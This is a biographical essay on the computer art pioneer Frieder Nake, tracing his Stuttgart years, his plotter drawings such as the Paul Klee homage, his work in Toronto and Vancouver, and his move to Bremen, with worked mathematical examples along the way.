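# Frieder Nake: from Stuttgart mathematics to Bremen computer science

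## How did a mathematics student in Stuttgart come to program a drawing machine?

Frieder Nake, born in Stuttgart in 1938, is a German mathematician and computer scientist who became one of the first three people to exhibit drawings made by computer in 1965. He became professor of computer science at the University of Bremen in 1972. The Deutsche Biographie entry *Nake, Frieder* lists him as a mathematician, graphic artist, computer scientist and artist.

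Nake studied mathematics at the Technische Hochschule Stuttgart, later renamed the University of Stuttgart. According to ZKM's *Frieder Nake* (2010), a biography from the media art museum in Karlsruhe, he also attended the philosopher Max Bense's lectures. Printed records give the titles and dates of his theses, but nearly everything else about how he came to program a drawing machine comes from interviews he gave more than half a century later.

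### Two theses

The oldest item in compArt's *Veröffentlichungen (Frieder Nake)*, Nake's own publication list, is his diploma thesis of 1963, *Über lineare Maximumaufgaben mit Ganzzahligkeitsbedingungen* (on linear maximisation problems with whole-number conditions). The aim in such a problem is to find the largest value of a weighted sum whose quantities must stay within certain limits and be whole numbers. Suppose a workshop earns 5 marks on a table and 4 on a shelf. A table takes 6 hours and 1 board, a shelf takes 4 hours and 2 boards, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 boards. If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be 3 tables and 1.5 shelves, for 21 marks. Dropping the half shelf leaves 19 marks, but making 4 tables and no shelves earns 20. Rounding therefore misses the best whole-number plan, which has to be found by a different method. With two products, all the combinations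 can be checked on paper, but with fifty there are so many that the work needs a computer.

Nake received his doctorate in 1967, after he had already exhibited his drawings. His dissertation was titled *Über die Anzahl der reellen Lösungen zufälliger Gleichungssysteme* (on the number of real solutions of random systems of equations). His supervisor was Walter Knödel, the mathematician who directed the university's computing centre. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Walter Knödel* lists Nake among his doctoral students. Leonardo's *Frieder Nake*, a short biography, places the doctorate in probability theory.

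A simpler problem, which the mathematician Mark Kac treated in 1943, gives an idea of the question. The theorem is Kac's and not Nake's, and it concerns a single equation where Nake studied systems of them. A polynomial of degree n, a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ, has n roots if complex numbers count, but only some of those roots are real, and how many depends on the coefficients. Kac let chance choose the coefficients, each independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and asked for the average number of real roots. Edelman and Kostlan, in *How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?*, give the answer for large n as

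(2/π) ln n + 0.63, approximately.

At degree 100 this comes to an average of about 3.56 real roots, and at degree 1,000 to only about 5. *Around the "Fundamental Theorem of Algebra"* (2025) restates the result as a probability of about (2/π)(ln m)/m that a root of a random polynomial of large degree m is real. It credits a version of this result to Littlewood and Offord in 1938.

Edelman and Kostlan derive the formula geometrically, treating the list of coefficients as a direction in a space of n + 1 dimensions. A number t is a root exactly when that direction is perpendicular to the direction of the list (1, t, t², …, tⁿ). As t runs through the real numbers, the second direction traces a curve on a sphere, and the average number of real roots equals the length of the curve divided by π. Most of the real roots lie near 1 and −1, because further out the highest power tends to outweigh the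 other terms, and closer to zero the constant does.

The answer also depends heavily on the distribution of the random coefficients, so a mathematician in this field has to specify one. Edelman and Kostlan show that if the variance of each coefficient is the matching binomial coefficient instead of 1, the average number of real roots becomes √n. At degree 100, that average is 10 instead of 3.56.

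A system consists of several equations in several unknowns, and a solution has to satisfy all of them at once. Two quadratic equations in x and y, for instance, usually describe two curves in the plane, such as an ellipse and a hyperbola, which may cross at four points or not at all. If the coefficients are random, the number of crossings is also random, and one can study how it behaves. Like Nake, Ludwig Arnold studied such questions in Stuttgart. He completed a doctorate under Knödel in 1965 and published *Über die Nullstellenverteilung zufälliger Polynome* (1966), on how the roots of random polynomials are distributed.

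### Knödel's commission

Students in Stuttgart could not study computer science as a subject in the early 1960s. In *Frieder Nake Discusses Algorithmic Origins and True Computer Images with Bettina Munk*, Nake recalled that research on computing took place within mathematics, electrical engineering and, to some extent, linguistics, while the computing centre handled the computer work of the whole university. In July 1968 he co-wrote a proposal for a computer science department at Stuttgart.

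Artsy's *Frieder Nake*, a few lines on an art-market website, dates his first use of a computer to an internship at IBM in 1959. Nake begins his own account of the drawing machine in 1963 and doesn't mention IBM, so the earlier date is less certain than the rest.

By 1963 he had a job at the computing centre. In *An Interview with Frieder Nake* (Amerika, 2022), he described the job as something between a teaching assistant and a software developer. He helped the person in charge of the program library, a stock of ready-made programs for other people's calculations. The university's engineers relied on these programs, and Nake has said that writing for them taught him to program without errors. In 1966 the journal *Computing* published two of his "certificates", short notices on algorithms that had appeared there.

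Knödel, his director, came from Vienna and had held a chair in Stuttgart since 1961, the year he wrote the first German textbook on computer programming, according to MDWiki's *Walter Knödel*. One morning in 1963 he told Nake, then 24, that the centre was buying a drawing machine that would come without software for the centre's computer. In Amerika's interview, Nake says Knödel asked whether he would write the software. In *Think the Image, Don’t Make it!*, a September 2025 conversation with Wolf Lieser, the founder of the digital-art organisation DAM, Nake says Knödel simply gave him the job. DAM's public site has a notice of this conversation, *Frieder Nake Reflects on 60 years of Algorithmic Art*. In both versions Nake agrees immediately, although he had no idea how to do it. He told Lieser that he should have asked for a textbook and a month to think.

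The machine was a Graphomat Z64, a flatbed plotter that followed coded instructions to move a pen across a sheet of paper on a flat table. It was made by the company of Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, and Stuttgart received the ninth one. Customers normally got the software from the manufacturer too, but the Stuttgart computer was not a Zuse, so somebody had to write software that would let it work with the plotter. The computer calculated where the pen should go, translated this into the plotter's code and punched the code into a paper tape, which a person then carried to the plotter's tape reader.

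Nake wrote the program in machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes directly. He told Bauman (2024), in *Frieder Nake on “Machinic” Miracles*, that the computer had no operating system, only a very basic routine that somebody loaded each morning. Nake had to plan by hand, on a sheet of paper, where each command would go in the computer's storage, with one in cell 100, the next in cell 101, and so on. Adding a forgotten command was a serious nuisance, because the programmer had to shift all the later commands by a cell and then correct every instruction that referred to a cell whose contents had moved.

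Nake worked at the machine from eight in the evening until eight in the morning, because it was so slow that anything of aesthetic interest took many hours. Bauman asked him when he had slept. Nake answered that as a young man he had not needed to, and added that such anecdotes were "true and not quite true".

### The test at Bad Hersfeld

That remark is relevant to his best-known story. The software was ready before the plotter arrived, so Nake took his tapes to Zuse's works in Bad Hersfeld and tested them there.

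In the version Nake gave Lieser in 2025, he put a tape into the reader himself. The plotter began to draw, stopped after five minutes, and did the same each time he tried again. He gathered a few of the small round scraps of paper that punching tape leaves on the floor, glued them over selected holes in his tape, and asked the engineers if he could start again. This time the plotter finished the drawing.

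The repair works because each row across the tape is a pattern of holes and gaps that stands for one symbol. If a row reads hole, hole, gap, gap, hole, covering the first hole changes it to gap, hole, gap, gap, hole, which is a different symbol. Someone who knows the code by heart can therefore correct a wrong instruction with glue and a scrap of paper.

DAM Museum's *Frieder Nake on the beginnings of digital art*, from another interview with Lieser, gives a plainer version. The engineers load the tape, and the plotter makes one short stroke with a bend in it and stops. Nake changes the tape by hand, "as if I were the computer myself", and it works. He does not mention the glued scraps. Both versions agree that the first attempt failed, that he had no computer with him and that he repaired the tape from his knowledge of the code, and these points are probably right. But the plotter cannot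 have drawn for five minutes and made only a single short stroke in the same attempt. The scraps are plausible but depend on the 2025 telling, during which Lieser, who conducted both interviews, said he had never heard the story before.

### Computed chance

Once the software worked, Nake could have the plotter draw any line he could calculate, and he had to decide which lines to calculate. He told DAM Museum that in about early 1964 he decided to leave everything to chance and stop checking whether each result was mathematically correct, trusting that it would come right if he went on long enough. He said he gave up a little of his mathematician's ethos for the sake of aesthetics. Soon he was using chance within limits he set.

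A computer, however, produces only pseudo-random numbers, which look like the results of chance but come from a fixed formula. A simple example is to multiply the last number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Starting from 7, the series continues 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. The next number is hard to guess from the series alone, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate it. After sixteen steps the series returns to 7 and repeats.

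Nake's training in probability gave him an advantage here, or at least a source of pride. He told Bauman that he wrote his own random number generators while everybody else in computer art used standard ones. A good one, he said, would run for perhaps a month before it began to repeat, though he conceded that nobody looking at the drawings would notice.

### Max Bense

At the same time, Nake attended Bense's main lecture every semester, on Mondays at five in the afternoon. He remembers that all the intellectuals of Stuttgart came, that none of them understood a word and that everyone was thrilled. Bense worked with the semiotician Elisabeth Walther and the literary scholars Fritz Martini and Käthe Hamburger on two floors that the university rented in a commercial building. Hansjörg Mayer published the group's booklet series, *rot*. Computers were already familiar in this circle, as Theo Lutz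 had used one to generate text in Stuttgart in 1959.

Bense was then working on information aesthetics, the attempt to describe works of art with measures taken from information theory. The basic measure is Claude Shannon's, from 1948. If a picture is divided into 16 squares, each in one of four tones, the information per square, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the tones, where p is each tone's share of the squares. If each tone fills 4 squares, every share is 1/4 and the sum is 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 bits. If the tones fill 8, 4, 2 and 2 squares, it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. A picture in a single tone scores zero. This number measures how hard it is, on average, to guess the tone of a square, and so gives a precise meaning to the idea that one picture is more ordered than another.

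The measure also does not reflect how the squares are arranged. Shuffling the 16 squares from neat stripes into a scatter leaves the result at 1.75 bits, because the calculation uses only how often each tone occurs. Finer measures can take neighbouring squares into account, but arithmetic alone cannot show whether any such number captures what people value in a picture.

On 5 February 1965, at the opening of an exhibition of computer drawings by the mathematician Georg Nees, Bense introduced a second term, generative aesthetics. Information aesthetics measures finished works, whereas generative aesthetics produces aesthetic objects from explicit rules and procedures. Nake has compared it with the linguist Noam Chomsky's generative grammar, in which rules yield correct sentences. Bense's text, "Projects of generative aesthetics", came out in number 19 of *rot* for the opening. Nake told Munk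 that it was superb but hard to read, and he later began calling it the "Manifesto of Algorithmic Art", though Bense had not used that term.

Nake learned programming at the computing centre and the mathematics of chance from mathematicians, not from Bense. By his own dating, he was also letting pseudo-random numbers steer his drawings about a year before Bense's text appeared, so the text cannot have prompted him to start. Bense's lectures may well have done so. According to Artsy's biography, information aesthetics inspired Nake's first computer art, and a student who heard Bense every Monday had good reason to think that a calculated drawing might interest philosophers. Nake kept using Bense's vocabulary in his own writing. He published an article on information aesthetics and computer graphics in 1968, a piece on generative aesthetics in a 1970 anthology in Bense's honour, and a book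 on aesthetics as information processing in 1974.

Nees was closer to Bense in that he took his doctorate under him in 1969, with a thesis entitled *Generative Computergraphik*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Georg Nees*. Nake's doctorate was in mathematics and did not include his drawings. By his own account, Nake approached Bense about the drawings after Nees's exhibition. He said that he had such images too, some of them from 1964, and invited Bense to see them at the computing centre.

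## What did Nake's programs draw, and how were the drawings received?

The drawings that Nake offered to show Bense came from compArt ER56, a set of programs for the Stuttgart centre's ER56 computer, made by Standard Elektrik Lorenz. The computer graphics society ACM SIGGRAPH dates the set to 1963–65 in its award citation, *SIGGRAPH 2025 Distinguished Artist Award* (2025). Nake wrote two more programs in Stuttgart, Walk-through-raster in 1966 and Matrix multiplication in 1967/68. He wrote both in ALGOL 60, an early programming language, for the centre's newer Telefunken TR4.

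IASLonline's *NetArt* describes a procedure that Nake shared with Nees and with A. Michael Noll of Bell Labs in New Jersey. The programmer picks a few graphic elements, writes rules for combining them, sets how often each may occur and leaves the rest to a random generator.

### Lines, circles and a spike

Nake designed his programs as flowcharts, diagrams of steps and branches that he drew by hand and tested on paper. Rottmann (2021), in *Programm und Diagramm*, reconstructed the rest of the procedure from documents and conversations with Nake. Nake punched the program into a tape and fed it to the ER56 computer, which punched a second tape for the plotter. The ER56 had no screen, and its console showed only digits, so he could not see a picture until the plotter drew it.

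Nake also used pseudo-random numbers to test the plotter. Sending the pen to a few randomly chosen positions, rather than to every one, was enough to show with reasonable probability that the plotter worked.

The early drawings are simple. Art Fund's page on *Polygonzug 6/7/64 Nr. 2* and five other early works describes a random polygon from 1964 and four groups of overlapping hatched rectangles from 1965, now in the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London. In *4.5.65 Nr. 3*, a circle dissolves inwards and outwards in growing swerves until a spike breaks the pattern. Nake told Lieser that the program could not interpolate between two points there, so the pen had to deviate to continue. He thinks the spike defines the whole image.

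Nake described to Lieser, step by step, how he made his bundles of straight lines, also from 1965. The program divides the sheet into invisible fields. In one field it generates a short straight line at random and chooses a point on it to fix a carrier line. It moves along the carrier at random intervals, drawing lines up and down from it at changing angles, then repeats the process in the next field. In an invented example, a carrier 40 millimetres long might get lines at 3, 10, 12 and 21 millimetres, at angles of 80, 84, 91 and 95 degrees. Lines this close in position and angle fan out or cross, and viewers see them as a bundle.

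Here Nake fixed the fields and the sequence of steps, while pseudo-random numbers determined the positions, intervals and angles. He then judged the results and, as he told Lieser, threw a lot away. Sometimes he stopped the plotter before a drawing was finished. On a sheet dated 16 March 1965, he noted that the full drawing took 17 minutes and that he had stopped it after seven and a half.

### Homage to Paul Klee

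Nake's best-known drawing, *13/9/65 Nr. 2*, dates from 13 September 1965. That summer he had been leafing through a small book of black-and-white drawings by the painter Paul Klee. He told Smith (2019), in *An Interview with Frieder Nake*, that they looked simple enough to program, but that imitating the stroke of Klee's hand by algorithm would have been stupid. He was more interested in how Klee built scenes out of small elements. Another source was Klee's painting *Hauptweg und Nebenwege* (1929), roughly "main road and side roads".

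In 1966 Nake published a list of everything in the drawing that he had left to pseudo-random numbers. Spalter Digital's *Hommage à Paul Klee, 13/9/65 Nr. 2 (Homage to Paul Klee)* reproduces it, and it shows how the picture comes together:

1. Horizontal bands cross the sheet. Random numbers vary the width of each band at the left edge.
2. The lines between the bands bend as they run to the right. Random numbers set the bends, but the lines may never cross.
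3. Each band consists of four-sided cells. For every cell, a random number determines whether it stays empty or receives vertical lines or triangles.
4. Further random numbers set how many lines or triangles a cell receives and where they go.
5. Random numbers also set how many circles there are, where they lie and how large they are. The plotter added the circles in a second pass.

Nake fixed the horizontal layout, the rule against crossing and the small stock of signs. V&A's *Hommage à Paul Klee, 13/9/65 Nr.2* describes the same division, with a framework that he set and random variables used to select from a given number of options. Even with these limits, if a sheet had 10 bands of 12 cells (invented figures), the three possible fillings alone would allow 3¹²⁰ patterns, a 58-digit number, before the program placed any triangles.

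The plotter took three hours to make the drawing, and somebody had to stay nearby because ink dried in the pens and damp paper buckled until Nake pressed it flat by hand. People liked the result and wanted copies, so he ran the punched tape again. The tape held the finished instructions for the pen, with all the random choices already in them, so each run produced the same picture apart from differences caused by the ink and paper.

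Nake told Munk that he did this perhaps twenty or thirty times before he had a silkscreen edition of 40 made. DAM Projects' *Hommage à Paul Klee (1965-67)* gives his estimate as 30 or 40 plotted copies and dates the silkscreens to 1966. Nobody knows exactly how many copies he plotted. The drawing got its title, *Homage to Paul Klee*, later. Nake told Smith that he adopted it in 1966, when Carl Laszlo of Basel asked him for a series of similar drawings to go with 200 special copies of the magazine *Panderma*.

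### Walking through a grid

*Der Bericht zum Projekt macS* (Nake, Haasner and colleagues, 2004), the report of a student project in Bremen, describes the Klee drawing as the product of rather ad hoc programming, but Walk-through-raster as a very general program with two layers. One of its chapter titles connects the raster drawings with Markov chains. A raster is a grid of cells, and a Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the present one.

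In an invented example of such a chain, a program fills the cells of a picture with dots and dashes. After a dot, the next cell gets another dot with probability 0.9 and a dash with probability 0.1. After a dash, it gets a dot with probability 0.4 and another dash with probability 0.6. In the long run, one cell in five holds a dash, and the dashes come in runs that average 2.5 cells. If the program chose every cell independently, with the same share of dashes, the runs would average only 1.25 cells, without the visible clusters that the chain produces.

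This fits Rottmann's account of Nake's methods in general, which says that he worked with conditional probabilities rather than giving all outcomes equal chances. In a program of this kind, the programmer sets the grid, the signs and the probabilities, and pseudo-random numbers determine the sign for each cell. According to the V&A, Nake could get many different drawings from this one program, and he could not predict how a drawing would look until the plotter had finished it.

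### Matrix multiplication

The four probabilities in the example form a square table, or matrix, with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). Mathematicians call such a matrix stochastic because all its numbers lie between 0 and 1 and each row adds up to 1. In *Matrix multiplication*, Nake turned stochastic matrices themselves into pictures.

Nake explained the method in a text for the auction house Phillips, which offered *Matrix Multiplication Series 34* in 2022. The program chooses a random square matrix, for example one with 20 rows and 20 columns, and repeatedly multiplies it by itself. The picture shows some of the resulting matrices, nine of them in Series 34. Nake divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and gives each a colour, and every number in a matrix becomes a small square in the colour of its interval.

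The invented 2 × 2 matrix is small enough to work by hand. The first number of its square is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, and the other three follow in the same way. Suppose that numbers below 0.25 are green, those from 0.25 to 0.5 yellow, those from 0.5 to 0.75 red and those above 0.75 blue:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Colours, first row | Colours, second row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.60 | blue, green | yellow, red |
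| 2nd power | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40 | blue, green | red, yellow |
| 5th power | 0.806, 0.194 | 0.775, 0.225 | blue, green | blue, green |

By the fifth power the two rows have the same colours, and the picture is two vertical stripes. Further multiplication brings both rows closer to (0.8, 0.2). The rows of any stochastic matrix without zeros converge like this, so the picture depends a good deal on the choice of powers, as well as on the choice of intervals.

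DAM's *Matrix Multiplication (1967-68)* likewise describes how repeatedly multiplying a matrix produces new matrices, which then become coloured signs. Chance plays a smaller part here than in the Klee drawing, because pseudo-random numbers fill only the first matrix and arithmetic determines the rest. Nake wrote for Phillips that the artist's contribution shrinks to dividing up the range and choosing the colours, and that a program could take over even those decisions.

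### Three exhibitions in 1965

Nake published a dated chronology of early computer art in the 2004 project report because he kept finding errors in serious sources. It lists Nees first. Nees had calculated his drawings at Siemens in Erlangen and showed them in Stuttgart from 5 to 19 February 1965. The artists who came to the opening grew restless.

Noll and his Bell Labs colleague Béla Julesz followed with an exhibition at the Howard Wise Gallery in New York from 6 to 24 April. Noll's pictures included simulations of works by Piet Mondrian and Bridget Riley, and Julesz showed random patterns from his experiments on perception. Their equipment wrote the images on microfilm, which they enlarged photographically. Noll had made his first picture in 1962, a year before the earliest drawings by Nees and Nake.

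The third exhibition ran from 5 to 26 November at Wendelin Niedlich's gallery and bookshop in Stuttgart, where Nake spent his Saturdays reading. Nake told Lieser that he had described his images to Niedlich as like those of Nees, only better, and that Niedlich had checked his calendar and offered him November. Bense wrote an opening text but did not attend, and the writer Reinhard Döhl read it out.

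Accounts differ on whether this was Nake's exhibition alone. Nake spoke to Munk as if it were, and ACM SIGGRAPH mentions only his drawings. But his own chronology lists works by Nake and Nees, and Smith, Art Fund and *1965 + 60 Years of Algorithmic Art with Computers* (Gerhard and Nake, 2025) also name both men. Nees probably took part, since Nake drew up the chronology to correct mistakes and had no reason to add another artist to his first show. The invitation could settle the matter, but Lieser, who mentions that it carried a text by Konrad Zuse, doesn't say whose names were on it.

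### Prices, a prize and the press

Visitors to Niedlich's gallery asked what the drawings cost. Nake already believed that art prices had little to do with art, so he charged for plotter time. He had noted how long the plotter took to draw each sheet, and he multiplied the minutes by a fixed rate in D-Marks. He left out the computing time because there was little of it. Lieser remembers prices of 50 or 60 D-Marks in pencil on the backs of quite large works. In 2022, Phillips estimated Series 34 at £20,000 to £25,000. Nake told Amerika he was almost certain that he was the first person to sell computer art, but no sales records from the other two exhibitions support this.

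Nake won the computer art contest of the American magazine *Computers and Automation* in 1966, a year after Noll won it. He also showed his drawings at the German Computing Centre in Darmstadt from 15 January to 15 February 1966, alongside computer music by Max Mathews and others and computer texts by Gerd Stickel.

The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* gave the Darmstadt exhibition half a page on 9 February. Nake remembers a mocking article in which he sits in a café flicking cream off his trousers while the computer makes his pictures next door. The critic, Günther Vogt, called the work "reine Maschinenkunst", pure machine art. According to Rottmann, though, Vogt qualified the talk of pictures at the push of a button by describing the programmer's preparatory work. This makes the review somewhat fairer than Nake remembers. *Der Spiegel* ran an article that Nake found slightly smug, and two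 television programmes filmed him at the computing centre.

Artists were friendlier. The painter K. O. Götz invited Nake to lecture at the art academy in Düsseldorf, and Otto Beckmann wrote from Vienna to propose a collaboration.

Nake had work in two large international exhibitions in August 1968. *Cybernetic Serendipity*, which Jasia Reichardt curated at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London, drew between 40,000 and 60,000 visitors. According to Nake, the idea came from Bense, who suggested computer art to Reichardt on a walk through London in 1965. In Zagreb, *Tendencies 4* combined an exhibition with a symposium on computers and visual research. Nake was proud to be included in both, but he told Smith that he expected computer art to remain marginal.

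### "Is it really art?"

Many journalists asked Nake this question in the early years. As Vogt's phrase suggests, if the machine makes the picture, it is hard to see what the artist has done.

Nake's slogan is "Think the image, don't make it." The artist does the thinking by writing a program, which the machine uses to make the image. He told Munk that a program describes a whole class of images, of which any single sheet is only one instance. Pseudo-random numbers take the place of a traditional artist's intuition, and the programmer selects from the results by taste, as other artists do. Bense (1990) also considered the program the essential part of what he called artificial art. The 1967 portfolio of Matrix multiplication contains a printout of the code along with its twelve drawings, according to Spalter Digital's *Matrizenmultiplikation (Matrix Multiplication)*.

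The programmer also shapes a class by making some of its images far more likely than others. Rottmann gives the example of a program that randomly blackens cells in a grid. With 100 cells and even odds for each, an entirely black sheet belongs to the class, but its chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so nobody will ever see it. Nake set both the rules and the odds, and the plotter's drawings depend on the odds as much as on the rules.

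The argument works well against the charge that the machine was the artist. The flowcharts, hand-punched tapes and interrupted drawings in Rottmann's reconstruction support it, although they also show that Nake did more of the making than his slogan implies. The argument is less convincing about where the work lies. Nake sold individual sheets, and he redrew one of them some thirty times because people liked that picture rather than another from its class. He also doesn't equate chance with intuition. He told Lieser that no machine will ever achieve anything comparable to intuition, so random numbers can replace it only in the sense that they settle choices a painter would settle by feel.

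Most of these statements date from decades later, but Nake had already expressed similar views in the 1960s. In 1967 he denied that programming pictures had anything to do with eradicating the soul or abolishing the creative process. In 1969 he wrote that each painter is "a restricted picture generator", and that a program that generates pictures is one too.

None of this proves that the drawings were art, and Nake later held that no argument from their maker could. In the 2004 project report he wrote that an artist produces only the work, and that society turns it into art by exhibiting, reviewing, buying and discussing it. On this view, the journalists who kept asking whether the drawings were art were part of that process.

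## Why did Nake leave Germany, stop making computer art and then move to Bremen?

Nake went to Canada in 1968, the year of the London and Zagreb exhibitions. In the University of Bremen's *His Last Lecture* (2024), a profile drawing on a 2021 interview, he says he emigrated because he found German higher education too rigid. He told Bauman that he had not wanted to return. He made both remarks half a century later, but they fit the proposal for a computer science department that he co-wrote in July 1968, while he was still trying to change things in Stuttgart.

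Nake's first post abroad was a temporary one at the University of Toronto. The Hungarian-born computer scientist Leslie Mezei invited him there as a postdoctoral fellow, and the two worked together in 1968/69, according to ZKM's *Leslie Mezei*. Mezei founded the university's Computer Graphics Group, developed two early graphics languages and made computer art himself. Nake recalls in *Information Aesthetics* (2012) that his stipend let him do whatever he wanted, and he decided to take Bense's generative aesthetics more seriously.

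### A picture made to measure

In Toronto, Nake wrote Generative Aesthetics I, a program that started from numbers the finished image had to match, whereas his earlier programs had started from signs and rules for combining them.

The numbers came from information aesthetics. The mathematician Helmar Frank had defined a colour's surprise as log₂(1/p)/H and its conspicuity as p × log₂(1/p)/H, where p is the colour's share of the image and H is Shannon's average information per square. A rare colour is surprising, but a colour also has to occur fairly often to be conspicuous. Nake could confine each colour's surprise, conspicuity and share to a chosen range.

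He also used a score for the whole image. The American mathematician George Birkhoff had proposed dividing order by complexity, and Rul Gunzenhäuser had translated this into information theory. Gunzenhäuser took H as the complexity. As the order he took redundancy, the proportion by which H falls short of its maximum. With r colours the maximum is log₂ r, and the score becomes

m = 1/H − 1/log₂ r.

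Nake could ask for the highest or the lowest score that his limits allowed. In an invented example with four colours, each has to fill between an eighth and a half of the image. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 then score highest, with H again 1.75 bits and m about 0.07. Equal shares score zero. With the number of colours fixed, the score depends only on H and grows without bound as one colour takes over, so asking for the highest score without limits would lead to an almost blank sheet.

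Nake's own version was a non-linear optimisation problem, too complicated to solve by inspection. The program checked whether any solution existed and, if so, approximated the best one. But the solution was only a list of shares, and a second program had to turn it into an arrangement of colours. It divided the image into four equal quadrants and distributed the colours among them without changing the totals. For an image of 16 squares with the shares above, the first division might look like this:

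| Quadrant | Blue | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole image | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The upper left quadrant has only one colour, so it is finished. The program divides the other three again and continues until every area has a single colour or has reached the minimum size. Computer scientists later named this structure a quadtree.

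Nake had no colour plotter in Toronto, so he used a line printer, which printed a symbol for each colour and a list of the measures. The printer was fast enough for whole series of experiments. In *Construction and Intuition* (2012), he describes how he and a group of young artists turned two of the printouts into pictures by gluing small pieces of coloured cardboard to panels 128 centimetres square. His mother threw one away, and the other is in the Museum Abteiberg in Mönchengladbach.

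Through this work, Nake realized that Shannon's measure ignores arrangement. The 16 squares in the example can form 5,405,400 different images, all with the same score. He also came to think that researchers were wrong to apply Shannon's formula to single pictures, because it describes a source that keeps sending messages. By his account, his time in Toronto ended his belief in numerical aesthetics.

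Nake has since wondered whether he gave up too early. In *Construction and Intuition* he admits that he ran too few experiments, did not plan them systematically or analyse them carefully, and never invited other researchers to try the program. Better experiments might have shown whether people prefer images with high scores, but they could not have fixed the measure.

### Stuttgart again, then Vancouver

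Nake probably returned to Stuttgart after Toronto. In *Technology and Art 15*, a report on a computer graphics symposium at Brunel University, near London, in April 1970, Benthall (1970) described him as "from Stuttgart University". This is thin evidence, because a magazine critic could have had an out-of-date affiliation. If he did return, his lasting move to Canada came in 1970, when, according to Leonardo's biography, he became an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver.

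At Brunel, Nake presented a paper on two picture-generating programs. Benthall found its intellectual rigour "tragic in its misdirectedness". He argued that nothing has aesthetic properties outside a particular social and cultural setting, which would leave Nake's formulas with nothing to measure. He also thought computer graphics had nearly reached a dead end as art.

The university in Vancouver hired Nake to teach computer graphics. He told Bauman that he discussed this with the head of department two days after arriving, and that at the end of the conversation the head mentioned Nake would also be teaching computational linguistics. Nake had no real idea what that involved, but in the four weeks he had to prepare, he learned enough to start a seminar.

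The new subject was related to his own, since computational linguists write formal rules for sentences and Nake was working on formal descriptions of pictures. In 1971 he published a proposal for a language that could define arbitrary two-dimensional signs. The following year the International Federation for Information Processing held a working conference in Vancouver on graphic languages, which are notations for describing pictures to a computer. Nake edited the proceedings with Azriel Rosenfeld and wrote the postscript. compArt also lists a paper he wrote with Albertus Pieké on the design and implementation of a graphic programming language, for a meeting in Erlangen in December 1972.

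### Three notes in *Page*

Nake told Munk that his doubts about computer art began in Toronto and lasted until he wrote three short texts in Vancouver. He published them in *Page*, the bulletin of the Computer Arts Society in London. In "Statement" (No. 8), he announced that he would no longer take part in exhibitions. Benthall dates No. 7 to March 1970, and Studio International (1970) quoted No. 10 that October, so Nake may have written "Statement" before he got to Vancouver.

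Nake's second note, *There should be no Computer Art*, appeared in *PAGE* No. 18, which the Bremen database dates to October 1971. Nake's own publication list wrongly gives 1970. He could not have written the note that year, because it cites an article that Bense published in May 1971. The October date also fits the dates of later issues. According to the Computer Arts Society's *PAGE Magazine Archives*, No. 20 appeared in February 1972 and No. 21, with Nake's third note, "Technocratic Dadaists", in March.

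The argument of the second note has five premises:

1. Computers have given artists interesting new methods, but they have not added to the range of results. Nake found this easy to admit and cited Benthall among the critics who held it against computer art.
2. Art dealers, rather than artists, create new styles. They bring out a new one every year, much as the fashion and car industries do.
3. Computer art is one of these fashions. The mystique of the big machine frightens artists and persuades the public that its products are beautiful.
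4. Artists are becoming aware that they provide bourgeois society with an aesthetic justification. Some reject prizes, disrupt exhibitions or form cooperatives. Technologists who arrive with new methods and accept the laws of the market help to preserve what these artists are fighting.
5. Only "the rich and the ruling" care about aesthetic information for its own sake. The majority receive it along with other information.

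Nake concluded that nobody needed more works of art, least of all computer art. He suggested using computers to make, for example, a film about the distribution of wealth, with an attractive presentation that would make the content more interesting.

The first four premises support a narrower conclusion that Nake also stated, that computers should not supply pictures for galleries, but his title goes further. If dealers are the problem, an artist can keep making drawings and avoid the dealers, as the cooperatives did. Nake himself had resisted the market to some extent by pricing his drawings by plotter time. The fifth premise would support the title's broader claim, but Nake gives no evidence for it, and the demand for cheap copies of his Klee drawing counts somewhat against it. The fifth premise would also rule out most painting, so it gives no special reason to object to computers.

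The note also casts some doubt on Nake's later account of Toronto. It ends by proposing four research projects. One would test the existing aesthetic measures by experiment. Another, on aesthetic information in education, propaganda and people's surroundings, was to rest on "a rigorous numerical definition". Nake would hardly have asked for this in 1971 if he had stopped believing in numerical aesthetics in 1969, so his disillusionment was probably slower than he remembers.

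Contemporary evidence better supports a political motive. ACM SIGGRAPH explains that Nake did not see how he could contribute to computer art while campaigning against capitalism. This agrees with the note, where his main objections concern money and power and he does not mention the results of Generative Aesthetics I.

Nake was turning away from computer art just as the art world was taking more notice of it. In 1970 the Venice Biennale included his work in a special exhibition, *Proposal for an Experimental Exhibition*. Its curator, Dietrich Mahlow, showed computer art alongside Russian Constructivism, Concrete Art and Op Art. In 2012, Nake counted the Biennale among the signs that he might have resigned too soon.

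Nake did not leave the art world all at once. In 1972 he contributed a screenprint to *Art ex Machina*, a portfolio of six computer art prints that Gilles Gheerbrant published in Montreal in 200 signed copies. He titled his accompanying text "Should we praise or condemn Gilles Gheerbrant?", which suggests that he knew his taking part was awkward. He told Munk that after the three notes he stayed away from the art world until about 1984.

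### A radical university

In Canada Nake often read a shortened edition of a German weekly newspaper. From it he learned that Bremen was about to open a university whose ideas about teaching were in some respects revolutionary, and he wrote to ask how to apply. The university opened officially on 14 October 1971, and Nake joined it in 1972.

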